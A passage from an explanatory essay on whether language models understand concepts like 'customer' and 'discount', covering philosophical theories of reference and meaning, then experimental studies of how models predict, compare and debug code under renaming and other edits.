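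Kripke and Putnam's arguments are best known for their application to names and to words for natural kinds such as water. "Customer" and "discount" are neither, but Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that ordinary nouns behave similarly. A man who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh says something false about arthritis, which affects only joints, because his word means what it means in his community. In the same way, a new shop assistant who believes that a discount is a fee for pensioners, and announces that the 70-year-old owes one, says something false about discounts. So reference is easy to inherit for both words. But it can't be the same as understanding, since the shop assistant refers to discounts while being badly confused about what they are.

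Kripke thought that borrowing a name needs an intention. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for a pet aardvark has not borrowed the name's reference to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some implicit intention to go along with the community may be necessary, and leave open whether models can have one. They warn against asking more of models than of children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact. Izzy learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and they expect most people to say that his words refer to the outside world. But Izzy is a person, so someone who shares Hattangadi and Schoubye's view can say that Izzy has the intentions a model lacks.

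According to Millière and Buckner, Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can substitute for the intention, because developers build models to carry on the patterns of use in their training text. His argument covers proper names and natural kind terms, so it would need to be extended to "discount". Pepp (2025) argues that the intention isn't required, because people can pass on a word's reference by repeating it mechanically or even involuntarily.

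Without intentions, however, it is hard to tell a mistaken use of an old word from the start of a new one. Suppose a discount of 16 reduces a price to 64, and a model stores the 64 in a variable named `discount`. If a human programmer did this, her intention would decide whether she had made a mistake about discounts or had given a handy name to something else, as with the aardvark. Mechanical repetition seems to leave this undecided. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, suggests looking at the wider pattern of use, since people attribute reference to one another by noticing how they draw distinctions and take corrections. If the model renames the variable when the owner objects, and can say that the discount itself is 16, the name looks like a slip. On this approach, though, a history of borrowing a word is no longer enough for the model to refer to something with it.

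### Copies and new names

A model could also produce meaningful text without being a speaker. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this idea as "bibliotechnism", the view that models are a cultural technology, like printing presses, and that their words get their meaning only from the human writing they derive from. Similarly, a photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page fell into the copier by accident.

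The difficulty is that models write sentences no one has written before. Lederman and Mahowald respond with examples of simple text generators. One program copies single words at random from human texts. Its words refer, but any sensible sentence it produces is a fluke and means nothing as a whole. Another program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with a random one. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", a new sentence that is false but meaningful. Because this program reliably preserves the structure of its input, the new sentence inherits its structure as well as its words. By the same reasoning, a model's explanation of the shop's discount rules could have derivative meaning even if its wording were new.

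Hattangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistical stand-ins for meaning. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but whose sentences have very different meanings from those in English. If texts in English* had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same internal settings as one trained on English and would write the same things. The factory machine with the shop's numbers is a small-scale version of this.

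An externalist can accept all of that. Putnam described a Twin Earth where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A child there could learn the word "water" just as a child here does, but would use it to refer to that other substance, and nobody concludes from this that the child's word refers to nothing. The English* example shows that a model's internal settings don't determine by themselves what its words refer to, which externalists already hold.

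Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a more serious difficulty for bibliotechnism, which is that models can apparently invent a name for something new and go on using it. A model might propose a scheme called "Quiet Tuesday", with 15% off for anyone who orders on a Tuesday morning, and then use the name correctly throughout the shop's code. No earlier text used the name for that scheme, so the model can't have copied the name's reference from earlier text.

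The simplest explanation, in their view, is that models have beliefs, desires and intentions of a limited kind. They rely on interpretationism, the theory that a system has such states if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Anyone who finds this theory at all plausible should count new names as some evidence of intentions. Someone who rejects it can look for another explanation, such as Pepp's suggestion that models have a more primitive ability to keep a particular object in mind. But "customer" and "discount" are old words, so the difficulty about new names doesn't stop a model's uses of them from having derivative meaning.

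### A place among other concepts

All of these replies are attempts to find a link between words and things. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), as summarised by Millière and Buckner, argue that much of meaning doesn't need one. For example, the phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful because of its connections to other concepts, even though no such machine exists. On this view, a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, that is, what follows from it and what it follows from.

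Part of the role of "discount" is that someone who gets one pays less than the ordinary price, and that nobody can get one on something that is free. A customer is someone who can return the goods, complain about the bill or take their business elsewhere. People write about these connections all the time, so text is a good place to learn them. The confused shop assistant refers to discounts but hasn't grasped these connections, so he draws the wrong conclusions from the word.

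Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that a pattern of inferences doesn't determine its own interpretation. For example, a logic student learns to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of the two from "A and B". An electronic circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages, but we don't credit it with the concept of conjunction. The factory machine raises the same problem for "discount", because the factory's version of `final_price` does everything to speeds that the original does to prices.

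This is more convincing for a small pattern than for a large one. The machine matches seven lines of code, but it has no counterpart for a refund, a birthday or a complaint. Each extra connection rules out some alternative interpretations, but adding more will never rule out all of them, because English* is supposed to match every connection in the language. The natural remedy is to combine the two approaches, so that the history of the word determines what "discount" is about and its conceptual role determines how well someone grasps it.

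Even then, a statistical association might not amount to an inference. Millière and Buckner note that inferences are governed by norms. A person who grants that the 70-year-old gets a discount but denies that she pays less has made a mistake and should take back one of the claims. A model that only assigns a high probability to "pays less" after "discount" might imitate this inference without being bound by the norms. Another worry is that Ned Block's original version of the theory required concepts to mediate between what a system senses and what it does, and a model that only continues text doesn't sense or act in any straightforward way.

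### Functions acquired in later training

Coelho Mollo and Millière's own solution starts from theories of how animals' brain states come to represent things. A later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, sets out two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

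The information comes from text, since people write about the world they live in, and the selection comes mainly from later training. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers about which museums offer discounts to pensioners, and mark down the false ones. Training will then tend to keep internal states that distinguish museums with a discount from those without, because those states make the answers true. This gives the states the function of tracking discounts. They can then also misrepresent a museum, as when a state that indicates a discount occurs for a museum that charges everyone full price.

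The argument doesn't automatically extend to code, because the shop's tests and the factory's tests would select for the same internal states. A state could gain the function of tracking customers if people rated the model's advice on handling complaints, since good advice depends on facts about customers.

People who rate answers also make mistakes, which raises the harder problem of what training selects for. If raters never check with the museums, an internal state that tracks what raters believe about discounts will be rewarded at least as much as one that tracks the discounts themselves. Philosophers discuss a similar problem about frogs, whose brains respond to flies but occasionally also to bees. Asking what evolution selected this response for can settle what it represents only if the history of selection favours one answer. For the model, it would help to base rewards on what the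 museums actually charged rather than collect more ratings from the same people, which would not help.

In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a model differs from a simple controller that keeps a machine running at a steady level, since people tune the controller's internal states for success too. One could answer that the controller represents something in a very thin sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this without changing their view much, because they don't claim that grounding brings understanding. They also suggest that a model's states may have content that matches no human concept. For instance, a state that helps with questions about discounts might track any case in which someone gets better terms than other people.

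### What a discount consists of

The blog post repeats a surprising consequence of the theory, that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. This is easier to accept for discounts than for coconuts. Someone who knows coconuts only from text has missed how they look and taste and how heavy they are, but it is hard to say what the same person has missed about discounts. A shop can mark a discount with a red sticker, but the sticker isn't the discount, and in an online shop the only visible sign may be a lower price.

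Searle, who invented the Chinese room, later wrote an influential account of such things in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He distinguished brute facts, such as there being snow on a mountain, from institutional facts, such as a piece of paper being money, which hold only because people accept them. His formula for institutional facts is "X counts as Y in context C", and he thought that they typically bring rights and duties with them. In this shop, paying 64 for something priced at 80 counts as getting the senior discount, and the shop's announcement gives the 70-year-old a right to it.

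The amounts customers pay don't determine whether a shop gives discounts. Suppose another shop prices the same article at 64, adds a surcharge of 25% for anyone under 65, and halves the surcharge for members. Customers aged 65 or over pay 64 there, younger members pay 72, and other younger customers pay 80, just as in the first shop. Yet only the first shop gives discounts. No one could discover this by watching people pay, because it depends on which price the shop has presented as the ordinary one. Shops present that price mostly in words and numbers.

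So price lists and terms of sale help to create the discounts they describe, and a model trained on such documents has had fairly direct contact with part of what establishes a discount. The model's own output can play the same role, since `final_price` determines what each customer pays once the owner installs it. But the function does this on her authority. The model can name and describe "Quiet Tuesday", but nobody is entitled to 15% off until she adopts the scheme.

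Understanding an institution probably doesn't require taking part in it, since a historian can understand medieval tolls without owing any. A better objection is that institutions rest on things that aren't institutional. Searle thought that every chain of "counts as" must end in brute facts, and a saving of 16 matters to people because of what they can do with it, such as buy food. Someone who had never needed anything might learn every rule about discounts and still not understand customers, because they would miss why people want discounts.

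### Understanding that a customer is a person

The customers of `final_price` have ages, so they are people rather than companies, and the owner can meet them, talk to them and wrong them. If the function contains `> 65` by mistake, a 65-year-old non-member pays 16 too much. A test would detect only the wrong price, but the shop has also broken a promise to the customer, and she may resent it.

P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) gives a reason to think that this matters for understanding people. Strawson contrasted attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which we have towards people we deal with as people, with an "objective" attitude, in which we see someone as a thing to manage or treat. A system limited to the objective attitude might predict every complaint and still not understand what it is to owe someone an apology. A defender of the experience requirement can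 add that attitudes like resentment involve feelings. On this view, nobody fully understands what it is to cheat a customer without having felt something like being cheated, or what a discount means to a poor pensioner without having been short of money.

But people regularly understand others whose experiences they haven't shared. The shop owner may be 30 and still know why pensioners value the discount. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, studied an extreme case, people born with little or no ability to feel pain. Their ratings of painful situations described in words didn't differ from those of other people, and they were about as good at recognising pain in faces. But when they watched videos of painful events in which the victim showed no reaction, they gave lower and more variable ratings.

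These results are evidence against requiring someone to have had the very experience in question. They are much weaker evidence against requiring some experience or other, because the patients had presumably known fear, sadness and embarrassment. The patients' lower ratings of the videos also suggest that missing an experience can leave a gap that shows only when other cues are absent.

It seems reasonable to divide the concept of a customer into parts. Much of what a shop needs from it concerns who has promised what to whom, who may complain, and what would put things right. These are rules and relations, like the ones that make up a discount, and it is hard to see why learning them should require feelings. Understanding what it is like for a customer to be humiliated at the till is more likely to require experience. A model that lacked this understanding would still have a limited understanding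 of customers.

Whether a system understands something, whether it is conscious and whether it has moral status (whether it matters for its own sake how others treat it) are separate questions. A newborn baby feels hunger, and it is wrong to hurt it, but it has no idea what a discount is. A system might also understand discounts thoroughly and feel nothing. So unless understanding requires experience, an argument that models aren't conscious doesn't show that they don't understand customers.

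### Beliefs and desires

Several of the arguments above depended on whether models have intentions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine this together with beliefs and desires, and treat it as separate from whether a model's words mean anything. A person who pronounces French sentences without knowing French has beliefs and desires, whether or not they mean anything by the sentences.

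They point out that almost every theory explains belief and desire through some mixture of internal representations and dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that models have internal representations of the world, but they are less sure about dispositions to act. On an interpretationist view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views of the world that would have to be true for those actions to succeed. The system must therefore behave consistently enough for such beliefs and desires to be the best explanation of what it does.

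Goldstein and Levinstein's most striking evidence comes from coding agents, models that use tools such as code editors to work through long tasks. An agent asked to add a discount to the shop's website may write a plan, change several files, run the tests, find that 65-year-olds pay too much and correct the comparison. Such an agent seems to believe that the test failed and to want it to pass. But Goldstein and Levinstein see complications: the user sets the goal, most agents start each session without memories of the last one, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies without a unified set of goals.

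The source of the goal seems the least important of these, since a shop assistant also takes instructions from the owner. The lack of memory is partly a matter of engineering, and many systems now combine a model with external memory, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in their blog post. But if such a system keeps a record of the shop's discount rules, it is unclear whether the belief belongs to the model or to the whole system.

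Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which is hard to reconcile with a settled goal. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied behaviour. The second reply needs independent support, because almost any behaviour could be an attempt to please someone. Varying the wording would help show whether an agent keeps pursuing the same end by different means. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence so far inconclusive.

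Cappelen and Dever (2025), whom Millière and Buckner discuss, are much more confident. They argue that we reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and that models answer questions by the same standard. Since only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, they conclude that we are justified in attributing both to models. A critic can reply that the everyday standard works for people because we already know they have minds, and that a recorded timetable also answers questions in a loose sense.

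Desires also bear on moral status, because on one influential view a being is harmed when its desires go unsatisfied. It would then matter whether a coding agent really wants its tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein add that moral status may require more, such as consciousness. The agent could want the tests to pass without knowing what they are for, so whether it has desires is a separate question from whether it understands discounts.

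### How researchers divide

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed language-processing researchers in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Respondents were almost evenly split, with 51% agreeing. For models that also learn from other material, such as images, 67% agreed. So a sizeable minority thought the obstacle was training on text alone, which fits a concern with sensory grounding. Because the question was about what some model could do, the answers are weak evidence of what those researchers would now think of current models.

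*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler et al., 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. These figures don't update the 51% from 2022, because a researcher can consistently believe that a model understands language but has no subjective experience.

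## Experiments that test whether models know what a program does

A model that knows what `final_price` computes should be able to predict the price for any customer. Its predictions should also depend on what the code does rather than on how the code looks, and researchers can check this by editing the code. A meaning-preserving change leaves every output the same. Renaming is the simplest example. With `a` for the customer, `b` for the age, `c` for the price and `d` for membership, the function looks like this:

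```python
def f(a, c):
    if a.b >= 65:
        return c * 0.80
    elif a.d:
        return c * 0.90
    else:
        return c
```

It still computes the same prices. So does a version that turns the last two branches round, with `elif not customer.is_member` leading to the full price and `else` leading to 10% off. Other edits change the meaning, though often only for a few customers. At a price of 80, the correct outputs are:

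| Edit | 65-year-old non-member | 70-year-old member |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 64 |
| New names | 64 | 64 |
| Last two branches turned round | 64 | 64 |
| `>` in place of `>=` | 80 | 64 |
| Membership checked before age | 64 | 72 |

A system that guessed from the names might answer 64 for anyone who sounds like a pensioner. It would still be right after the branches were reordered, but it would miss the effect of the change to `>`. A system that changed its answer after every edit would catch the change to `>` but go wrong when only the names changed. A good experiment therefore uses both edits that change the function's result and edits that don't. It also needs suitable inputs. The change to `>` doesn't affect the result for the 70-year-old, so a researcher who asked only about that customer would learn nothing from it.

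### Predicting the output

The most direct test is to give a model a program and an input and ask for the output. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, tried this at Google with models of up to 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest model solved 59.6% of a set of short Python exercises, counting an exercise as solved if at least one of 80 attempts passed the tests. But it generally couldn't predict what a program would return for a particular input, even after extra training on that task. Austin and colleagues thought this suggested that what the models were doing fell far short of understanding.

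On Reid and Vempala's scale, giving the right output in simple cases is the first level and writing the code is the third. The Google models could often write the code without being able to give the right output, which would be strange in a person. This fits the suspicion that a model can produce a working `final_price` without being able to work out what a 70-year-old pays. The models' training data also contained very little code. Pages containing code supplied 18.7 billion of the 2.81 trillion training tokens, about 0.7%, and the developers had not deliberately included source code files.

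By 2025 this failure had largely disappeared, at least for fairly short programs. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave four models 96 solutions to programming-contest problems, all with more branching than `final_price`. Qwen3-Coder 480B and DeepSeek V3 each predicted 99.3% of the outputs correctly, GPT-4o 82.9% and Llama 4 Maverick 80.2%. On 37 longer and more complicated programs, the scores ranged from 76.6% to 92.6%. The test sets differ from the one used in 2021, so the scores don't measure progress exactly. The 2025 instructions also told the models to work through each program step by step before answering, which probably helped.

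Some of the right answers may have come from memory. Le and colleagues tested this with new inputs whose correct outputs differed from those in the original collection. This is like asking what the 70-year-old pays on a price of 100 and seeing whether the model answers 64, the familiar result for a price of 80. Llama 4 Maverick gave the old output in 9 cases on the contest programs. It did so in 5 cases when the code had confusing names and in 3 when the names were misleading, so familiar names had apparently helped it retrieve a stored answer. DeepSeek V3 never did this on the contest programs, so this kind of memory probably doesn't explain its 99.3%.

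### Taking away the names

Le and colleagues replaced the names in the programs in four ways, using neutral labels such as `var1`, long strings of nearly identical characters, medical terms such as `adrenaline`, and names that suggest the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up. They tested four models on two collections of programs, which gave 32 comparisons with the original code. Accuracy fell in 31 of them, and the changes ranged from a gain of 2.3 percentage points to a loss of 23.8. Many of the losses are too small to mean much on their own, because one collection has only 37 programs and a single program changes its score by 2.7 points. But such a consistent pattern is hard to explain by chance.

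Averaged over the models and both collections, scores fell by 3.6 points with misleading names, 5.3 with neutral labels, 5.6 with medical terms, and 11.7 with the nearly identical strings. If the models mainly got their answers from what the names mean, misleading names should have done the most harm, but they did the least. The nearly identical strings may have made it harder to keep track of which variable was which. A person reading a version of `final_price` with the variables `lllll1l1` and `llll1ll1` would have the same trouble, even if they understood discounts and `if` statements.

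Names matter more when the task is to describe what a program is for. In one of Le and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o recognised a program as the game Minesweeper. After the renaming, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Its scores for summarising whole programs like this one fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. Scores for the contest programs, whose names were already short and uninformative, changed much less.

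The lower scores may not show a worse grasp of the program. A summary of `f` that only describes multiplying `c` by 0.80 is accurate. Adding that `c` is a price would be a guess, because the factory could use the same code for its machine. GPT-4o, which also graded the summaries, compared each with a reference that described the program's purpose, so a correct line-by-line description could lose marks for leaving out information that the renaming had removed. This explanation is weaker for Minesweeper, since someone who knows the game well might recognise it from the rules alone.

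### Familiar and unfamiliar forms

A program can also look unfamiliar because of its structure. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models from 2023 on four concepts: how the branches of an `if` depend on its condition, which statements can be swapped, how a variable connects the line that sets it with the lines that use it, and the fact that names don't affect behaviour. They took correct programs, made an edit to each that didn't change its behaviour, and cut off both the original and the edited version partway through. The models had to complete both versions, and the researchers ran the completed programs against tests.

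They measured the effect of an edit on one program as

|pass(edited) − pass(original)|,

where "pass" is 1 if the completed program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The average over many programs is the share for which the edit turned success into failure or the reverse. Hooda and colleagues left out programs that a model failed in both versions, so the average covers only the cases where the model could do the task at least once.

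Depending on the model and the collection of programs, swapping independent statements changed the result for about 5% to 13% of the programs. Renaming variables changed it for 12% to 29%, and negating the condition of an `if` while exchanging its branches changed it for 16% to 33%. The largest effect, 34%, came from renaming a variable partway through the program, starting at a line that assigns it a new value. Each edit was tested on between 299 and 1,724 pairs of programs. Larger models generally did better.

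In the shop, the edit to the `if` would give the model a function that stops after `if customer.age < 65:` instead of `if customer.age >= 65:`. The next line now has to handle customers under 65. If the model writes the familiar `return price * 0.80`, they all get the pensioners' discount. In one example, Hooda and colleagues reversed the comparison in a program that adds up numbers along a path. StarCoder, one of the ten models, made the same kind of mistake by completing the program exactly as before.

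In StarCoder's training data, `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered the model's accuracy by 16.9%, while the opposite change lowered it by only 1.5%. So the model seems to have relied on similar conditions in its training data. The reversal in `final_price` might be easy, because replacing `>=` with the more common `<` didn't lower StarCoder's accuracy on average.

### When the answer should change

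All of these edits preserve the code's meaning, so a model that ignored the changed parts would do well on them. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of edit in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*. They asked GPT-3.5 and three smaller models to solve 164 programming problems in Java and in Python, then edited each model's own solutions so that an unfamiliar style wouldn't put the model at a disadvantage.

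Nguyen and colleagues call a model robust if its answer stays the same after an edit that preserves the program's meaning, and sensitive if its answer changes after an edit that alters the meaning. When models had to predict outputs, average robustness was 64% and average sensitivity was 47%. On average, then, they changed their answers after 36% of the meaning-preserving edits and 47% of the meaning-changing ones, a small difference of 11 points. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds of edit apart at all would presumably show no difference.

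However, a perfect model wouldn't necessarily reach 100% sensitivity. Changing `>=` to `>` affects only customers aged exactly 65, so for the shop's three test customers, who are 70, 30 and 70, the correct sensitivity would be 0%. Robustness doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so a model that always gave the wrong answer, 57.60, for the 70-year-old member would still be perfectly robust.

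The results for summaries are easier to interpret. The models' summaries of the original and edited programs were about 90% similar whether or not the edit had changed what the program did. In one example, Nguyen and colleagues reversed both conditions in a function that tests whether a number is prime. The new function returns false for every whole number from 2 upwards, but Code Llama still described it as a check for prime numbers. If a colleague typed `<` by accident in the shop's code and a model still reported "20% off for customers aged 65 or over", someone reviewing the change could miss the mistake.

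### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

Another way to test a model's understanding of what programs do is to show it two programs and ask whether they always do the same thing. No general method can decide this for every pair, but many pairs are easy. For instance, the two lines `p = price` and `return p * (1 - 0.20)` do the same thing as `return price * 0.80`. The two-line version just makes an unnecessary copy of a variable and writes 0.80 as a calculation.

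Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, made edits of these two kinds to 11 algorithms, writing four equivalent versions of each and four with a small bug. They gave the functions and variables uninformative names. In January and February 2025 they tested seven chatbot products on the programs, running each prompt ten times, and collected 3,080 responses. Two of the researchers read every response, partly because the end of an answer sometimes contradicted the beginning.

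According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots misjudged equivalent programs in about 41% of cases when the prompt gave no context, and in 29% when it explained which kinds of edit to expect. In the detailed results, the figure without context is 38% when all the versions were equivalent and 46% when half of them contained bugs. The short explanation helped, so some of the errors without it may have occurred because the prompt didn't make clear what kind of difference the question was about.

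The chatbots were much better at recognising programs that were not equivalent, and got about 93% of those right. This partly reflects a tendency to answer "not equivalent" too often when the code was unfamiliar, but the chatbots could also tell the two kinds of program apart to some extent. When both kinds appeared together without context, they accepted 54% of the equivalent versions and only about 7% of the faulty ones.

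Performance also depended on the product used to access the model. On the plain question, with only equivalent versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 77% right on its developer's website and 63% through Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant. A claim about what a model understands should therefore specify which system the researchers tested.

One recurring error concerned how Python itself works. If `prices` is a list, the line `sale_prices = prices` gives that list a second name instead of copying it. A program that then lowers the numbers in `sale_prices` also lowers the shop's ordinary prices. Laneve and colleagues report that only Claude and DeepSeek showed some ability to distinguish such references from real copies. Confusing the two, which many human beginners also do, is better evidence of a gap in understanding than a wrong answer about a program with peculiar names, because it concerns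 what an assignment does.

### Finding the same bug again

Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, tested how well ten models find mistakes in existing code, using 1,307 Java and Python programs. They inserted simple faults, such as a loop that runs one step too far or a `+` in place of a `-`, told the models what the program should do, and asked for the number of the faulty line. The models found between 4% and 83% of the faults, depending on the model, the language and the type of fault.

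When a model had found a fault, the researchers changed the program in ways that didn't affect what it did and asked the same model again, without any record of its first answer. They created 750,013 tasks. In 78% of cases, the models missed faults they had previously found. Average accuracy was 29.0% with misleading variable names, 25.6% with misleading comments, and 20.4% with dead code, which never runs or has no effect. For `final_price`, dead code might be a Christmas discount left under `if False:`.

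The 78% figure probably overstates the effect of the edits. A model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, and Haroon and colleagues describe no second attempt on the unedited programs. Suppose a model found each fault purely by luck, 30% of the time. On a second attempt it would miss about 70% of the faults it had found the first time, even if the programs hadn't changed. Real models aren't guessing to that extent, but without a repeat run we can't tell how much of the 78% comes from the edits.

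Some of the other results are less open to this objection. In Python, average accuracy fell from 42.9% when the researchers applied a change once to 29.3% when they applied it eight times, and variation between attempts doesn't explain why more edits did more harm. The position of the fault also mattered. Of the faults the models found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last. Reordering the functions of a Java program reduced accuracy by 83%, although the order doesn't affect what the program does. So a model might find the mistake in `final_price` when the function is at the top of the shop's code but miss it when the function is at the bottom.

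Newer versions of Claude and Gemini improved by only 1% to 2% in the study by Haroon and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest Claude model tested, found more of the inserted faults than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in five of the eight combinations of language and fault type. But for swapped arithmetic operators in Java, it found 31.7%, compared with 69.0% for the older model. A better grasp of semantics seems unlikely to produce such an uneven pattern.

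In 2021, Austin and colleagues found that models were generally unable to predict the outputs of programs. Later models could generally do this for short programs, but in 2025 they still depended on names, order and familiar forms. On simple tasks, the best models depended on these only slightly. DeepSeek V3 still predicted 98.6% of the contest programs' outputs when neutral labels replaced the names. The dependence was much stronger in longer programs, where the model had to find a fault rather than follow a given input. All of these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier and may not apply to newer ones.

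### What a failure shows

Misleading names also make code harder for human programmers to read. Suppose a new employee receives a version of `final_price` in which the variable `price` holds the customer's age and `age` holds the price. She will probably misread it at first, but her mistake wouldn't show that she doesn't know what `if` means. Names in real programs are mostly accurate, so relying on them is sensible and saves a lot of time.

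If accuracy drops after renaming, the model was using the names, but it may also have been following the code. The size of the drop is more informative than its existence. A system that relied only on names should do little better than guessing once they are gone, and the models that Le and colleagues tested did far better than that. A model can also fail at one task despite having an ability that shows in another. A chatbot that wrongly says that two versions of `final_price` behave differently might still predict the right price for each.

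The fact that people make mistakes too doesn't excuse every failure by a model. A programmer who suspects that the names are wrong can ignore them and trace the program on paper. This takes longer, but with enough time she should reach the same answer as before. A careful programmer is also very unlikely to miss a bug she had already found because someone moved the function further down the file. These studies mostly compare models with one another or with their own earlier answers. To find out how humanlike the errors are, researchers would have to give people the same edited programs and as much time as they needed.

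The strongest evidence that a model does not understand code comes from failures that a better reading strategy would not fix. Misunderstanding what `sale_prices = prices` does is one example, and continuing to describe a function as a check for prime numbers after its conditions have changed may be another. A person skimming the code could also make the second mistake, so it would help to know whether the model corrects itself when asked what the function returns for 7.

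### What a success shows

Success is most impressive when the program is new, its names are uninformative and the input is a boundary case, such as an age of exactly 65. A model that passes many such tests can't be reciting stored answers or guessing from the word "senior". On an ability-based account, this success is a large part of understanding a program's semantics, while on a model-based account it is only indirect evidence of understanding.

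However, the renaming that makes this a good test of program semantics also removes any mention of the customer. Restoring the original names doesn't make it a test of whether a model understands discounts, because the rules of Python are enough to get the right price, as they were for the student from a place with no shops. They are also enough to judge whether two programs are equivalent, and to find a fault when someone has already specified what the program should do. A model could do all of this perfectly without knowing that a 20% discount benefits the customer.

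## Experiments that test the concepts of price, discount and person

Suppose the shop starts issuing coupons, and a 70-year-old uses one for 10 off when she buys an item priced at 80. A model could add coupons to the pensioners' branch of `final_price` in either of these ways:

```python
return (price - coupon) * 0.80    # 56
return price * 0.80 - coupon      # 54
```

Both lines are correct Python, and knowing what each one computes doesn't help to choose between them. The customer always pays more if the shop subtracts the coupon first, by 20% of the coupon's value. A discount is whatever the shop has promised, so the right line depends on the coupon's terms or, if they don't cover this, on the owner.

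Another case needs no decision from her. A customer with no other discount presents a coupon for 100 off the same item, and `price - coupon` gives −20. The price should be 0, because shops don't pay customers to take their goods. The student from a place with no shops might not know this, although she could pass every renaming and equivalence test.

A model that returns −20 may lack this knowledge, or may have it but not use it. In other cases, the request may be unclear. It helps to know whether people make the same mistake, but few of the experiments measured this.

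### Numbers that should make no difference

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote in *GSM-Symbolic* that models commonly treat statements about a "discount" as "multiplication", whatever the context. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For a further set of questions, they added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis on three days, and five of the last batch are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini, an OpenAI model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

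These remarks lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model, fell from 80.7% to 18.0%.

The claim about discounts has less support, because Mirzadeh and colleagues don't report how often the error occurred. In a related example, Liam's school supplies total $291, and the question asks what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". o1-preview treated the 10% as a discount and answered $261.90. But models could often use a percentage correctly when it mattered. In one of the harder problems, a phone bill over $10 gets a 25% discount, so a bill of $24 becomes $18. On the set that includes this problem, o1-preview scored 94.0% and GPT-4o 88.0%.

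Some of the questions with irrelevant remarks are also unclear. One asks how much more some bread cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" part of each. The expected answer leaves out the donations, but a person could reasonably think they were meant to count, since school problems rarely include a number for no reason. To address this, Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant remark that the solution didn't use. This didn't change Llama 3 8B's score and slightly lowered Phi-3's, so at least for these two small models, unfamiliarity with the type of question can't be the whole explanation. They report no test of schoolchildren, so we don't know how many would subtract the small kiwis.

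Ivanova and colleagues argued that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used the wrong significance test for a different result, the smaller drop that occurred when only names and numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this drop is not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In Mind Matters' *Intelligence Demands More than Pressing a Lever to Obtain Water*, the economist Gary Smith describes how two later ones, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, left out a relevant factor when he asked whether to borrow $1,200 for one year at 12% interest or for 20 years at 1%. Both favoured the one-year loan because its total interest was lower, about $79 against $125. They didn't account for discounting in its financial sense, which makes a payment due in 20 years much less of a burden than one due now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the 20-year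 loan's payments are worth about $836 today and the one-year loan's about $1,245.

After a correspondent suggested that the question had been too vague, Smith asked again with the full repayment terms, and both models still ignored the timing of the payments. He concludes that models can't apply a principle from one problem to another. One problem is little evidence for that, and he doesn't describe asking either model what present value is. Perhaps both could have explained it but didn't apply it here. Many human borrowers presumably compare total interest too.

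### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. They begin by explaining that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the usual misunderstandings.

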